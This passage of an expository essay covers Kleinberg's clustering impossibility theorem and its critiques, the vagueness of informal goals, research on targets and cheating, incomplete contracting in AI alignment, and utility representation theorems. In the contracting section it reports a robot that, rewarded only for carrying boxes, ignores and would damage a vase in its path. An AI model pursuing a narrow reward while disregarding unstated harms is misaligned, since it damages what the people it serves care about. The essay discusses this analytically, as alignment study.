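A scale-invariant and consistent method can therefore never return both a partition and a finer version of it. For three points, it can return at most three of the five partitions, such as the three that pair two points and leave the third on its own. So the method cannot use the distances to decide whether to split one cluster in two while keeping the others unchanged. Kleinberg also proved the converse, that for any collection of partitions in which none is a finer version of another, some scale-invariant and consistent method can return every partition in the collection and no others.

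### What single linkage and k-means give up

Any two of the requirements are compatible. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, a method that starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. The user has to decide when to stop joining, and each of three stopping rules satisfies a different pair of requirements.

Three different rules can group the points 0, 1, 3, 4 and 7 on a line into the same clusters, {0, 1}, {3, 4} and {7}. The first rule stops joining clusters when three remain. The second joins clusters only across distances of at most 1.5. The third sets that limit at 25% of the largest distance in the data, which makes the limit 1.75 here. The rules respond differently to changes in the data.

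| Stopping rule | All distances doubled | Last point moved from 7 to 10 | Can it return every partition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clusters | Same clusters | Same clusters | No |
| Distances up to 1.5 | Five single points | Same clusters | Yes |
| Up to 25% of the largest distance | Same clusters | {0, 1, 3, 4} and {10} | Yes |

Fixing the number of clusters violates richness, fixing a distance violates scale-invariance, and the percentage rule violates consistency. In the example, moving the last point away only increases distances between clusters, but it raises the limit from 1.75 to 2.5. The two pairs are 2 apart at their closest, so the rule now merges them.

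Kłopotek and Kłopotek dispute the claim that any two of the requirements are compatible. They argue that two points have only one distance between them, which rescaling can turn into any other. A scale-invariant function therefore always gives the same answer for two points and cannot be rich. That is correct, but Kleinberg's claim that scale-invariance and richness are compatible covers only sets of three or more points.

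K-means is scale-invariant, since multiplying all distances by the same factor does not change which partition minimizes its objective. It is not rich, because it returns only partitions into *k* groups. Kleinberg showed that it is not consistent either, and an example with five points is enough to show why. The example uses the fact that the k-means objective for a group equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of its points, divided by the number of points.

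Suppose A, B, C and D are all 2 apart from each other, and E is 2.2 from each of them. With *k* = 2, the k-means objective is lowest when E has its own cluster. The other four points form six pairs, so the objective's value is 6 × 4/4 = 6. Grouping C and D with E instead would give 2 + 4.56 = 6.56. If the distances between A and B and between C and D shrink almost to zero and the rest stay the same, consistency requires E to keep its own cluster. But that partition now gives 4 × 4/4 = 4, while {A, B} and {C, D, E} gives only about 2 × 4.84/3 = 3.23, so k-means switches to the second partition.

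### Is consistency a reasonable requirement?

The k-means answer is not obviously wrong here. Four evenly spaced points have become two tight pairs, and the pairs are nearly as far from each other as they are from E. Someone who saw only the new data might not single out E.

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, make this objection with a picture of six clusters that turn into three. A similar example uses six pairs of points on a line, with the points in each pair 1 apart and the starts of neighboring pairs 10 apart. A method returns each pair as a cluster. The third and fourth pairs then move 1,000 to the right, and the fifth and sixth move 2,000. No distance between clusters has shrunk, so a consistent method must still return six clusters, although most people would now see three.

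Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the consistency requirement goes further than the intuition behind it, which is that pulling the members of a cluster together and pushing clusters apart should not make a clustering worse. But the same change may improve a rival clustering even more. They therefore apply the requirements to quality measures, which give a number to each clustering of a dataset, instead of to clustering functions. Consistency then means that such changes never lower the clustering's quality, and scale-invariance means that rescaling the distances leaves it unchanged. Richness means that every clustering, except the two trivial ones that put all points in one cluster or each point in its own, is the best for some set of distances.

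These requirements are compatible, and Ackerman and Ben-David prove it with a measure called relative margin. It uses one representative point from each cluster. For every other point, it divides the distance to the nearest representative by the distance to the second nearest, and it averages these ratios. The score is the lowest average that any choice of representatives gives, and a lower score means a better clustering. In the example with six pairs, the six-cluster answer scores 0.1 both before and after the move, while the three-cluster answer improves from about 0.35 to about 0.007. The move therefore changes which clustering is best without lowering the quality of the old one.

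This shows that Kleinberg's result depends on how he stated the requirements. Many different measures pass, though, so it does not supply an objective that suits everyone. Another measure that passes, weakest link, is based on the chains of points that connect the members of a cluster. It is the longest step these chains need, divided by the shortest distance between two clusters. A long row of closely spaced points can do very well on this measure, however far apart its ends are. The same row can do badly on relative margin, because its ends are far from any representative. The requirements therefore don't settle the conflict that Ben-David found in points along a line.

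Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, want a stronger guarantee, because an analyst who minimises an objective hopes that the partition with the lowest value is the natural one and stays so after a helpful change. They still require the answer to be consistent, but only when the natural number of clusters stays the same. They define that number as the *k* for which going from *k* − 1 to *k* clusters reduces the objective by the largest factor. Under the k-means objective, the natural number of clusters falls from six to three in the example above, so the method may change its answer.

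Single linkage satisfies the modified requirements on all data. K-means doesn't, but Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that it satisfies them when the clusters are well separated and similar in size. Their proof requires every point to be more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own, and the largest cluster to be at most 1.5 times the size of the smallest. K-means can fail Kleinberg's original version of consistency however well separated the clusters are.

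The result helps explain why k-means often works well in practice. But it excludes the doctor looking for 10 patients with a rare disease among 1,010, because those groups are too unequal in size. The natural number of clusters also depends on the chosen objective function, so the modification doesn't help choose between objective functions. Kłopotek (2024) raises a practical objection in *Wide Gaps and Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms for k-Means*. Software testers would like to use consistency to make new labelled datasets by moving the points in old ones and keeping the labels, but they cannot do this if they first have to know whether the best number of clusters has changed.

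### Distances and positions

K-means needs positions as well as distances, because it has to place cluster centres. Kleinberg's requirements apply to any positive numbers used as distances, including some that no arrangement of points could produce. Kłopotek and Kłopotek give an example in which A is 10 from B, A is 2.236 from C, and C is 6.708 from B. The route from A to B through C is then shorter than the direct route, which is impossible in ordinary space. They argue that a fair test of k-means should allow only distances between actual points in a space with a fixed number of dimensions.

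Consistency seems less reasonable under that restriction. Suppose a cluster on a line has points at 0 and 10, with other clusters at −10 and 20. Moving the point at 0 to 5 shrinks the cluster but also brings that point closer to the cluster at 20. To satisfy consistency, the cluster at 20 has to move further away, which in a crowded dataset may bring it closer to something else. *Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom* (2022) reports that in a space of fixed dimension, moving points continuously cannot produce the changes that consistency describes.

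Despite this objection, the three requirements still conflict when the data are real points. The short argument with a single cluster only involves stretching and shrinking distances, so it works in any number of dimensions, and Kleinberg notes that his longer proof can be adapted too. Kłopotek and Kłopotek also find that k-means still violates consistency on such data, but they question whether consistency captures the intuition about tighter clusters. They propose a replacement, centric consistency, in which the points of a cluster move towards its centre, and prove that k-means satisfies it.

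Kłopotek later kept Kleinberg's version of consistency and restricted the data instead. If every distance between points in different clusters is greater than √(2Q), where *Q* is the partition's k-means objective value, then that partition minimizes the objective and still does after any change that consistency allows. In his example, six points run from 1.1 to 1.6 and six more from 3.1 to 3.6, in steps of 0.1. The objective value is 0.35, so the gap between the clusters has to exceed 0.84, and it is 1.5.

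But *Q* is a total, so the required gap grows with the size of the dataset. If each of the 12 points stood for 100 customers, *Q* would be 35, and the gap would have to exceed 8.4. The two groups would look as distinct as before, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Three tasks that need different clusters

Ben-David suggests starting from what the clusters are for. He describes three tasks with different priorities but does not prescribe an algorithm for each.

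The first is to find duplicates among patient records from many clinics and hospitals. Each cluster should represent one person, so it is most important to keep very different records apart. If A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C clearly belong to different people, joining all three would be a serious mistake. A natural choice is max linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their two most distant members. The user can stop merging clusters once this distance is too large for two records of the same patient. This method sometimes separates similar records, so it may miss a duplicate.

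Predicting how far a fungus will spread through vegetation calls for the opposite priority. Nearby plants should share a cluster because the fungus is likely to pass between them. The first and last plants in a row can share a cluster even if they are far apart, since the fungus can travel along the row. Single linkage is suitable here, with a stopping distance equal to how far the fungus can jump.

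In the third task, a city groups neighbourhoods into school districts that should have roughly equal numbers of pupils. Neither kind of linkage takes size into account. K-means does to some extent, because a large group of scattered points adds many terms to the sum it minimises. It can split a dense neighbourhood and attach distant houses to one half. Ben-David lists this among its peculiarities, but a school planner might accept it. K-means does not guarantee balance, however. In the earlier example with a group of 10 points and a group of 1,000, it kept the two groups separate once they were far enough apart. A planner who needs equal districts should set size limits as constraints and minimise travel distance within those limits.

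Different clustering objectives can give very different answers, even on a small dataset. Suppose there are 100 points at 0, 100 at 3, one at 6 and one at 10, to be divided into two groups.

| Grouping by position | Smallest distance between groups | Largest distance within a group | k-means cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 3, 6} and {10} | **4** | 6 | 470 |
| {0, 3} and {6, 10} | 3 | **4** | 458 |
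| {0} and {3, 6, 10} | 3 | 7 | **57** |

Each grouping is best on one measure. If the points are plants and the fungus can jump 3 units but not 4, an outbreak at 0 will reach 6 but not 10. If the points are households, the k-means grouping gives one school 100 households and the other 102. The middle row suits someone who cannot tolerate large differences within a group.

Kleinberg's requirements also suit some of these tasks better than others. Scale-invariance makes no sense for the fungus. If every plant were twice as far from the others, the fungus might not be able to cross the gaps, and the clusters should change. Kleinberg describes scale-invariance as a ban on sensitivity to units of measurement, but an analyst who switches from metres to feet can also convert the stopping distance. Richness is unnecessary for a city that has exactly five schools, but useful for patient records, because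 nobody knows in advance how many patients there are. Ben-David adds that for such records, having more or fewer clusters is not better in itself, and that no satisfactory cost function exists for tasks of this kind.

According to Ben-David, few users choose a method in this way. When he asks scientists why they use an algorithm, they say it is common in their field, runs fast or came with their statistics package. He also criticises theorists for working so hard to approximate the minimum of a given objective. He argues that the gains are small compared with the harm from an objective that doesn't match the intended use. The examples above support him, but he does not measure how often the mismatch causes harm.

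### Are there true clusters?

In *What are the true clusters?*, Christian Hennig argues that even a scientist who wants to find the groups that really exist has to decide which real structure to look for, because the same objects usually belong to many real categories. He calls the scientist's aim realist, and contrasts it with constructive aims such as dividing customers for a marketing campaign, where useful groups are enough.

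In a later paper, *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021), Hennig gives the example of crabs, which a biologist can group by species or by sex, both of which are real groupings. Hennig concludes that each clustering method has its own implicit definition of a cluster, and that researchers have to decide which definition fits their question.

Biological species are among the best candidates for groups that exist independently of anyone's purpose, but identifying them still takes judgement. Biologists often define a species by which individuals can interbreed, while their data usually record genes or physical traits. They therefore have to decide how much genetic similarity to expect within a species, knowing that a mountain range may have kept two populations of the same species apart. Some species also vary much more than others in size and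 geographic range. Hennig considers k-means inappropriate for this task because it penalises large distances within a cluster too heavily.

Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon asked in 2012 whether clustering is a science or an art. Hennig argues that clustering need not be arbitrary just because the right answer depends on the aim. In his view, it becomes scientific when researchers state openly what kind of clusters they want and why, so that others can criticise the decision. For example, two biologists who agree on a definition of species can check whether a method finds groups that fit it. If they disagree about the definition, a lower k-means objective value would not settle the dispute.

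Kleinberg's theorem supports a limited version of this view. It shows that three general requirements for clustering can each seem plausible, yet no method can satisfy all three when they must apply to every possible set of distances. This conflict isn't apparent from the ordinary meaning of "group similar things together" and appears only when someone writes the requirements down exactly. But the theorem does not show that good clustering is impossible or that the right objective depends on the purpose. The evidence that purpose matters comes from tasks such as the fungus and the patient records, where the same row of points should form one cluster in one case and several in the other.

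The theorem also concerns what a method does on all possible data, whereas a user has one dataset. Ben-David observes that an algorithm may violate a requirement on some inputs and still meet it on the data the user cares about. When clusters are compact, similar in size and far apart, single linkage, max linkage and k-means can all return the same partition, and the choice of objective makes little difference.

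## What an informal human goal contains and what it leaves open

Grouping similar things became a definite task only when someone said what the groups were for. Everyday requests are often even less definite, but people carry them out without much trouble. Suppose Maya is going abroad for two weeks and asks her friend Tom, who will be staying in her home, to "keep the flat tidy while I am away". Tom will probably do this well, although she has told him very little. An optimising machine would need an objective function that assigns a number to every state the flat could be in, and whoever wrote it would have to settle many things that neither Maya nor Tom has thought about.

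### What "keep the flat tidy" leaves open

The request is ambiguous. Maya may want the flat to be tidy every day, perhaps because a neighbour looks in, or she may only want to find it tidy when she gets back. Suppose one more thing is out of place each day, and Tom clears everything up on the fourteenth evening. A function that counts misplaced things only on the last evening gives him a perfect score of 0. A function that adds up the counts from every evening gives him 1 + 2 + … + 13 = 91, compared with 0 for tidying daily. Whoever writes the function has to choose one meaning. Tom can usually tell what Maya meant from what he knows of her plans, and otherwise he can ask.

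"Tidy" is also vague, meaning it has no sharp boundary. One cup on the table doesn't make a flat untidy and forty cups do, but at no point does one more cup make the difference. Knowing which day Maya had in mind doesn't help with this. A function can set a cut-off at three cups, but then the fourth cup matters a great deal and the fifth doesn't matter at all. It can instead subtract a point for each cup, which avoids the cut-off, but someone must then decide how many cups are as bad as an unmade bed. Tom can keep tidying until the flat is clearly tidy, without having to set a boundary.

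Maya didn't tell Tom to keep her letters. It didn't occur to her, and she might have thought it rude to mention. A function that counts loose objects gives the same score whether the letters go into a drawer or the bin. Someone has to add a penalty or constraint for throwing away the letters, another for giving away the chairs, and so on for every unwelcome way of making a flat look emptier. Tom doesn't need this list because he knows what letters are for and how people feel about their post. Language models can also fill in many unstated limits of this kind.

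Tidiness may conflict with other things Maya wants. There is a half-finished jigsaw on the dining table, and she has also told Tom to make himself at home. Tom only has to decide what to do about this jigsaw in this flat, whereas an objective function must include a value for the jigsaw, measured in units of tidiness, that holds in every situation, including those that will never arise.

Maya can also change her mind. On the fifth day she may write that her sister is coming to sleep in the study, or she may come home and find that she misses the clutter on her desk. Tom will replace the old request with any new one she sends. An objective function stays the same until someone changes it, so its designer has to decide in advance who may change it and how.

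Finally, tidying depends on things having places to go. If Maya moved in last week and most of her belongings are still in boxes, Tom cannot put anything back where it belongs.

### Goals that depend on a pattern in the world

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people want), argues that most goals make sense only if the world contains a certain pattern, so most of the work of stating a goal precisely is describing that pattern.

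In one of his examples, a farmer wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. Hens form an approximate order, in that if hen A pecks hen B and B pecks hen C, A usually pecks C too. To check this in his flock, the farmer could draw an arrow from each hen to every hen she pecks and look for loops. If there are hardly any, he can rank the hens and see which one is third. If the hens peck one another in circles, the flock has no third place.

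Wentworth stresses that a goal can still make sense when the pattern it relies on is only approximate. Suppose that in a flock of six hens, the top three have a clear pecking order and the other three peck each other in a circle. The flock still has a third place, but it has no fifth place because the bottom three can't be ranked.

His other example is a factory worker who sorts blue, egg-shaped objects called bleggs into one bin and red cubes called rubes into another. Bleggs are also furry, slightly flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. As long as the objects form two clear clusters, the worker can put an occasional furry purple egg with the bleggs. If they formed a single cloud, the worker could still draw a line through it, but knowing which side an object was on would reveal little about its other properties. K-means would not expose this problem,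 because with *k* = 2 it divides the objects into two groups in either case.

A goal can therefore be meaningful before anyone can define it. Wentworth notes that people understood pecking orders roughly correctly for centuries before researchers measured them. Likewise, Maya can recognise a tidy flat without a definition of one. She relies on the pattern that most of her things have usual places.

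He gives two answers for cases where the pattern fails. Creating the pattern may be part of the goal, so the farmer tries to make his hens form an order. Or the person may pursue the purpose behind the goal in another way. Under the first answer, Tom might put up shelves in the flat full of boxes and give everything a place. Under the second, if Maya wanted the flat tidy because an estate agent is coming to photograph it, he could stack the boxes in the bedroom and close the door. Tom can't tell from her request which to do. The purpose may also depend on a pattern that fails. If the agent has cancelled the visit, there may be nothing left for Tom to do.

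### Does the ranking exist before anyone asks?

Suppose Tom messages Maya to ask whether he should put away the notes covering the study floor, and she needs ten minutes to answer. On one view, she already had a definite ranking of the possible states of her flat, which her original request described poorly, and she spent the ten minutes finding out where the notes came in it. On the other view, she had no ranking that covered the notes until she thought about them, so her request could not have described one.

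The disagreement begins with what a goal contains. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum calls an end indeterminate if its content leaves partly open what counts as achieving it. *Rational Powers in Action I* (2021), a blog post about the same theory, gives the example of someone who starts writing a book without having settled how good or how long it needs to be, or when it has to be finished. Tenenbaum also claims that all human ends are indeterminate, which seems too strong, since someone who wants to catch the 9:15 train either catches it or doesn't. But the second view needs only the weaker claim that many ends are indeterminate.

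*Rational Powers in Action IV* describes how such an end can conflict with a new one. Someone whose whole life is singing discovers marathon running. On her first training run she is too short of breath to sing well, and when she stops to hit a note she is no longer training properly. She cannot both sing as much as possible and run as well as possible, so she has to restrict at least one end. It is hard to believe that she already preferred some mixtures of singing and running to others, as a defender of the first view would say, because she had never thought of running until that week.

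The two views also differ on what people can deliberate about. If Maya's ranking is complete, she can deliberate only about how to satisfy it. This fits Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means, not ends. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai took the opposite position in his essay "Deliberation Is of Ends". He argued that choosing a means usually forces people to weigh the end against other things they care about.

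David Wiggins defended a different reading of Aristotle, in which the phrase usually translated as "means" covers two relations. Something can help bring about an end, as a cloak keeps a person warm, and people know what warmth is before they look for a cloak. Something can also be part of the end itself, as a clear study floor would be part of having a tidy flat. When Maya decides whether the study floor has to be clear, she is making her aim more specific.

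One objection to this account is that Maya might as well toss a coin, since it is unclear what could make one answer better than another if her original goal didn't settle the matter. Henry Richardson addressed this objection in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, where he observes that a person's other ends affect how best to specify any one of them, even when they conflict. Suppose Maya is writing a novel from the notes and wants to resume as soon as she is back. "Tidy, apart from the study" suits both of her aims better than "tidy throughout", so she has a reason to choose it, although she had not chosen it before.

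Richardson (1994) extends the argument to final goals, the things people value for their own sake, and claims that people can determine even these rationally. A practical doubt is that perhaps ordinary people never deliberate at that level, and the ultimate end is an invention of philosophers. Richardson tries to answer this doubt with realistic examples. The case of the flat doesn't depend on whether he succeeds, because tidiness is not an ultimate end for most people.

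In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings. One bet gave a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large one. (A 90% chance of £10 and a 20% chance of £45 would be such a pair, since each is worth £9 on average.) When people had to choose, many took the safer bet. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people asked more for the riskier one. Someone with a single fixed ranking should favour the same bet both times. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it, with real money at stake. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference as they answer, and that the form of the question affects the result.

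A defender of the first view can reply that a suitcase has a definite weight even when two scales give different readings. Likewise, a person may clearly prefer one bet to another and still misprice them, because pricing a bet is difficult. Random mistakes would not push so many answers in the same direction, but a biased way of measuring preferences would. This reply has some force, but people detect a biased scale by comparing it with a better one, and psychologists have no neutral way of asking about preferences to use for that comparison.

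A stronger reply defines Maya's ranking as the one she would reach if she had all the facts and thought everything through. That ranking could be definite even though she cannot yet report it, and she would discover it by deliberating. But the definition works only if careful thought would lead her to the same ranking whatever she considered first. Suppose she would leave the notes where they are if she thought about her novel first, but would clear them away if she thought about her sister's visit first. If neither train of thought contains a mistake, there is no single ranking for her to discover.

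Each view probably fits some parts of the request. Maya has never considered whether Tom might throw out her letters, but if he asked, she would object immediately, however he phrased the question. We can reasonably say that she wanted to keep them all along, and Tom could have found this out by asking. By contrast, if he asked how many stray cups are as bad as an unmade bed, her answer would probably depend on his phrasing. A function that used her answer would record a decision she made on the spot. Gaps of this second kind are also an obstacle to representing her goal by a utility function.

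### Acting on a goal that is still incomplete

People can manage with unfinished goals partly because they seldom look for the best possible outcome. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for a common alternative, in which a person decides what would be good enough, examines the options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. She raises her standard if good options are plentiful and lowers it if none qualify.

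Someone might rent the first two-bedroom flat she sees that costs less than £1,500 a month and is within half an hour of her work. Her search has constraints but no objective, so she never has to decide how many minutes of travel are worth another £100 in rent. She may miss a much nicer flat at the same price, and she still has to set the limits, which can be arbitrary. But she makes far fewer judgements than someone who ranks every flat in the city.

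Simon also wrote about ill-structured problems, which begin without a definite test for a solution. One of his examples is an architect designing a house. The client starts with a budget and a few wishes, and many of the requirements emerge only once the client can look at a drawing and object to it. The architect solves a series of smaller, better-defined problems, such as fitting a staircase into a hall, and each solution brings new requirements to mind, so the final test of the house develops along with the design.

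This works when the client and the architect keep talking. Strangers who cannot rely on goodwill often use a contract, which is hard to write for the same reason. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares drafting a contract with writing a reward function for a machine. An ideal contract would state what the hired person receives for every action in every situation. Economists and legal scholars have long regarded such contracts as unattainable in most cases, because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and a court cannot enforce a term about something it cannot verify. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

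Some of the gaps are deliberate. Parties who expect to know more later may plan to renegotiate, or leave a question to an adjudicator who will have better information. They may also avoid rewarding something that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an argument from economics for paying teachers a fixed salary. If pay depended on pupils' test scores, teachers would have a reason to spend less time on skills that are harder to test, such as creative problem-solving.

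Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, taken from an earlier paper on AI accidents, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward depends only on the boxes, so the robot ignores the vase. A human worker paid by the box will walk around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. They attribute this to the terms that law and custom add to her contract. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. She can work out what her contract requires by considering how other people would judge the accident.

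A general rule such as "damage nothing" could not replace that judgement. Nobody may care about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, but those same patients may care very much if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI systems will have to draw on norms outside the reward function. They want systems that can find out what the relevant norms require in a new situation, rather than systems with a particular community's norms built in, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

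Shared norms fill some gaps better than others. Almost everyone wants to keep their letters, so Tom can assume Maya wants to keep hers. But she is also saving a pile of old newspapers that would look like rubbish to anyone who didn't know her, and Tom can't tell that she wants them unless he knows her or asks.

### What happens when people make goals specific

Managers often try to avoid this interpretation by replacing an open goal with a precise target. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham spent decades studying the effects. In a typical experiment, researchers give some participants a specific, difficult target, tell others only to do their best, and compare what the two groups produce.

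One of the best-known field studies, published by Latham and James Baldes in 1975, concerned drivers who loaded logging trucks to only about 60% of the legal weight. After the researchers set a target of 94%, loads rose to about 90% within a few months. Even critics of this research accept its main finding, that specific, challenging goals raise performance. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of experiments, with thousands of participants on four continents, show this.

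Locke and Latham say that performance rises with the difficulty of the target as long as the person is committed to it, can reach it and has no conflicting goals. The last condition is easy to meet when the job is to fill a truck to a legal limit, but much harder in Maya's flat, where tidiness competes with the jigsaw and with Tom's own comfort.

Ordóñez and colleagues argue that targets are effective because they narrow people's attention, and that they do harm for the same reason. They describe an experiment in which Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph that was supposedly for a brochure about their business college. It contained both grammatical errors and glaring errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given an explicit goal to correct the grammar or the content. The vaguer instruction gave better results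 because the students could work out what a good brochure needs.

Adding a second target doesn't always help. When Gilliland and Landis gave participants in a stock-selection task difficult goals for both quantity and quality, the participants sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people may focus on the goals that are easier to measure and neglect the rest.

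Targets can also tempt people to cheat. In an experiment that Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma published in 2004, participants with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to overstate their performance than those without one, especially if they had narrowly missed the goal. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears set its car-repair staff a quota of $147 an hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. The company's chairman later admitted that the goals had helped to create the problem.

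People may also use a target to decide when to stop, which connects this research with satisficing. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a study by Camerer and others of New York taxi drivers, many of whom aimed to earn twice the daily cost of renting their cab. When it rained, more people wanted a taxi, so the drivers reached that sum sooner and went home. They could have earned more for the same total hours by working longer on busy days and less on quiet ones. The finding is disputed. The economist Henry Farber later analysed a much larger set of trip records and found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more.

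Locke and Latham replied sharply, and CBS News reported that they accused the critics of relying too heavily on anecdotes and of poor scholarship in general. On the cheating experiment, they wrote "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, quote this remark and agree that the finding is not typical, but suggest that it might become so if more studies gave participants a chance to cheat. Their other cases include General Motors, which in 2002 had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks and set itself a target of 29%. The company expanded its interest-free loans to attract buyers and lost money on each vehicle. Ordóñez and colleagues concede that such stories cannot prove that the target was the cause.

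The complaint about anecdotes is fair when applied to the companies. People remember Sears and General Motors because things went wrong there, so these cases don't show how often targets do harm. But even hundreds of experiments cannot detect harm elsewhere if they measure only the output that the target covers. The proofreading study avoids both problems, because the students all worked on the same paragraph and the researchers counted both kinds of mistake. It covers one short task, though, and neither side estimates how often the losses outweigh the gains.

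If Maya replaced her request with "wash the dishes every evening and vacuum on Fridays", the dishes and floors would probably be cleaner. Whether the flat was also tidier would depend on whether Tom took the list as everything she wanted or as a few examples.

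## When a goal can be expressed as a single number

Maya knew at once that she wanted to keep her letters, but she had no settled view on how many stray cups are as bad as an unmade bed. An objective function has to specify both. Representation theorems give the conditions a person's ranking must meet for some function to match it exactly.

### When the outcomes are certain

We can express a person's preferences over a finite list of options as numbers if the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. We can then give each option a number by counting the options that rank below it. If Maya prefers a tidy flat to a dusty one, and a dusty one to a flooded one, the tidy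 flat gets 2, the dusty one 1 and the flooded one 0.

Vague goals can break transitivity, even though it sounds hard to deny. Since no single extra cup makes the flat untidy, Maya may be indifferent between no cups and one, between one and two, and so on up to forty. A matching function would have to give all these states the same number, yet she clearly prefers no cups to forty.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that if a person's clear preferences are transitive, some function still gives the state she prefers a higher number, even if her indifference is not transitive. If her clear preferences are always for fewer cups, minus the number of cups is one such function. But it also ranks one cup above two, even if she is indifferent between them. The same result covers people who cannot compare some options at all. A function can match every comparison they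 make, but its numbers will also imply comparisons they did not make.

A group's preferences can violate transitivity even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers from a chatbot as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that no reward can match such a cycle. A's reward minus B's, B's minus C's, and C's minus A's would all have to be positive, but the three differences add up to zero.

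### Safety first, then speed

When quantities vary continuously, even a complete and transitive ranking may have no matching function. The economist Gerard Debreu gave the standard example in 1954. In one version, a carmaker compares designs by safety, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and speed, which can take any value between 0 and 200 km/h. The carmaker always prefers the safer of two designs, however small the difference, and considers speed only when they are equally safe. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

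Suppose that a function *u* matched this ranking. At each safety level, *u* would give the fastest design a higher number than the slowest, leaving an interval between the two numbers. These intervals would never overlap, because every design at a higher safety level ranks above every design at a lower one. Each interval would contain at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so every safety level would have a fraction of its own. A numbered list can include all the fractions, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can include every value between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions for every safety level to have its own, so *u* cannot exist.

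Fishburn gives the general condition that a continuous ranking must meet, besides completeness and transitivity, to be expressed as a single number. It requires a numbered list of benchmark options, possibly infinite, such that whenever one option outside the list ranks above another, some benchmark ranks between them. He concedes that the condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation. For a shopper who only wants a low price, the fractions can serve as benchmarks, because there is a fraction between any two prices. For the carmaker, a benchmark that ranks between two equally safe designs must have the same safety level, so every level would need its own benchmark, and there are too many levels for even an infinite numbered list.

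The problem disappears if the carmaker measures safety in steps. With whole-number scores, 201 × safety + speed matches the ranking, because one point of safety outweighs any difference in speed. If scores are in thousandths of a point, the multiplier rises to 201,000. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so in practice some function always matches the ranking. But two designs will hardly ever tie on a finely measured safety score, so speed will almost never matter. Someone who says "safety first, then speed" probably wants the fastest car that is safe enough, which makes safety a constraint.

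Another response is to use something other than ordinary numbers. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, represents rankings by lists of numbers compared in dictionary order. Rizza studies utility functions whose values come from number systems in which one quantity can be infinitely small compared with another.

Engineers who combine two measures into one number often give one of them only rough priority. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) concerns AI agents that search for information, and it adds a bonus for useful retrieval to the score for the final answer. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But a partly correct answer can outrank a better one. An answer that scores 0.6 with no retrieval progress gets 0.6 in total, while one that scores 0.5 with full progress gets 0.75. The researchers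 checked saved attempts for such reversals before choosing the weight. Despite these possible reversals, the bonus is useful because it gives the agent something to learn from when all its answers to a question score the same.

### When the outcomes are uncertain

Most actions can turn out in more than one way, so a person has to rank gambles as well as outcomes. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a ranking of gambles amounts to maximising the average of some utility function. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the four conditions, or axioms:

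1. Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
2. Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
3. Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted.
4. Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

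A ranking of gambles satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value puts the gambles in the same order. Continuity also provides a way to measure utility. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, the utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

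The driver's possible delays of 0, 50 and 90 minutes can each be given a utility, with 1 for no delay and 0 for 90 minutes. If he minimises his average delay, he is indifferent between a certain 50 minutes and a gamble with a 44% chance of no delay and a 56% chance of 90 minutes, so the 50-minute delay has a utility of 0.44. If he minimises the average squared delay, he needs a 69% chance of no delay to be indifferent, and the utility is 0.69. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but once they are chosen, his preferences determine the utility of the 50-minute delay.

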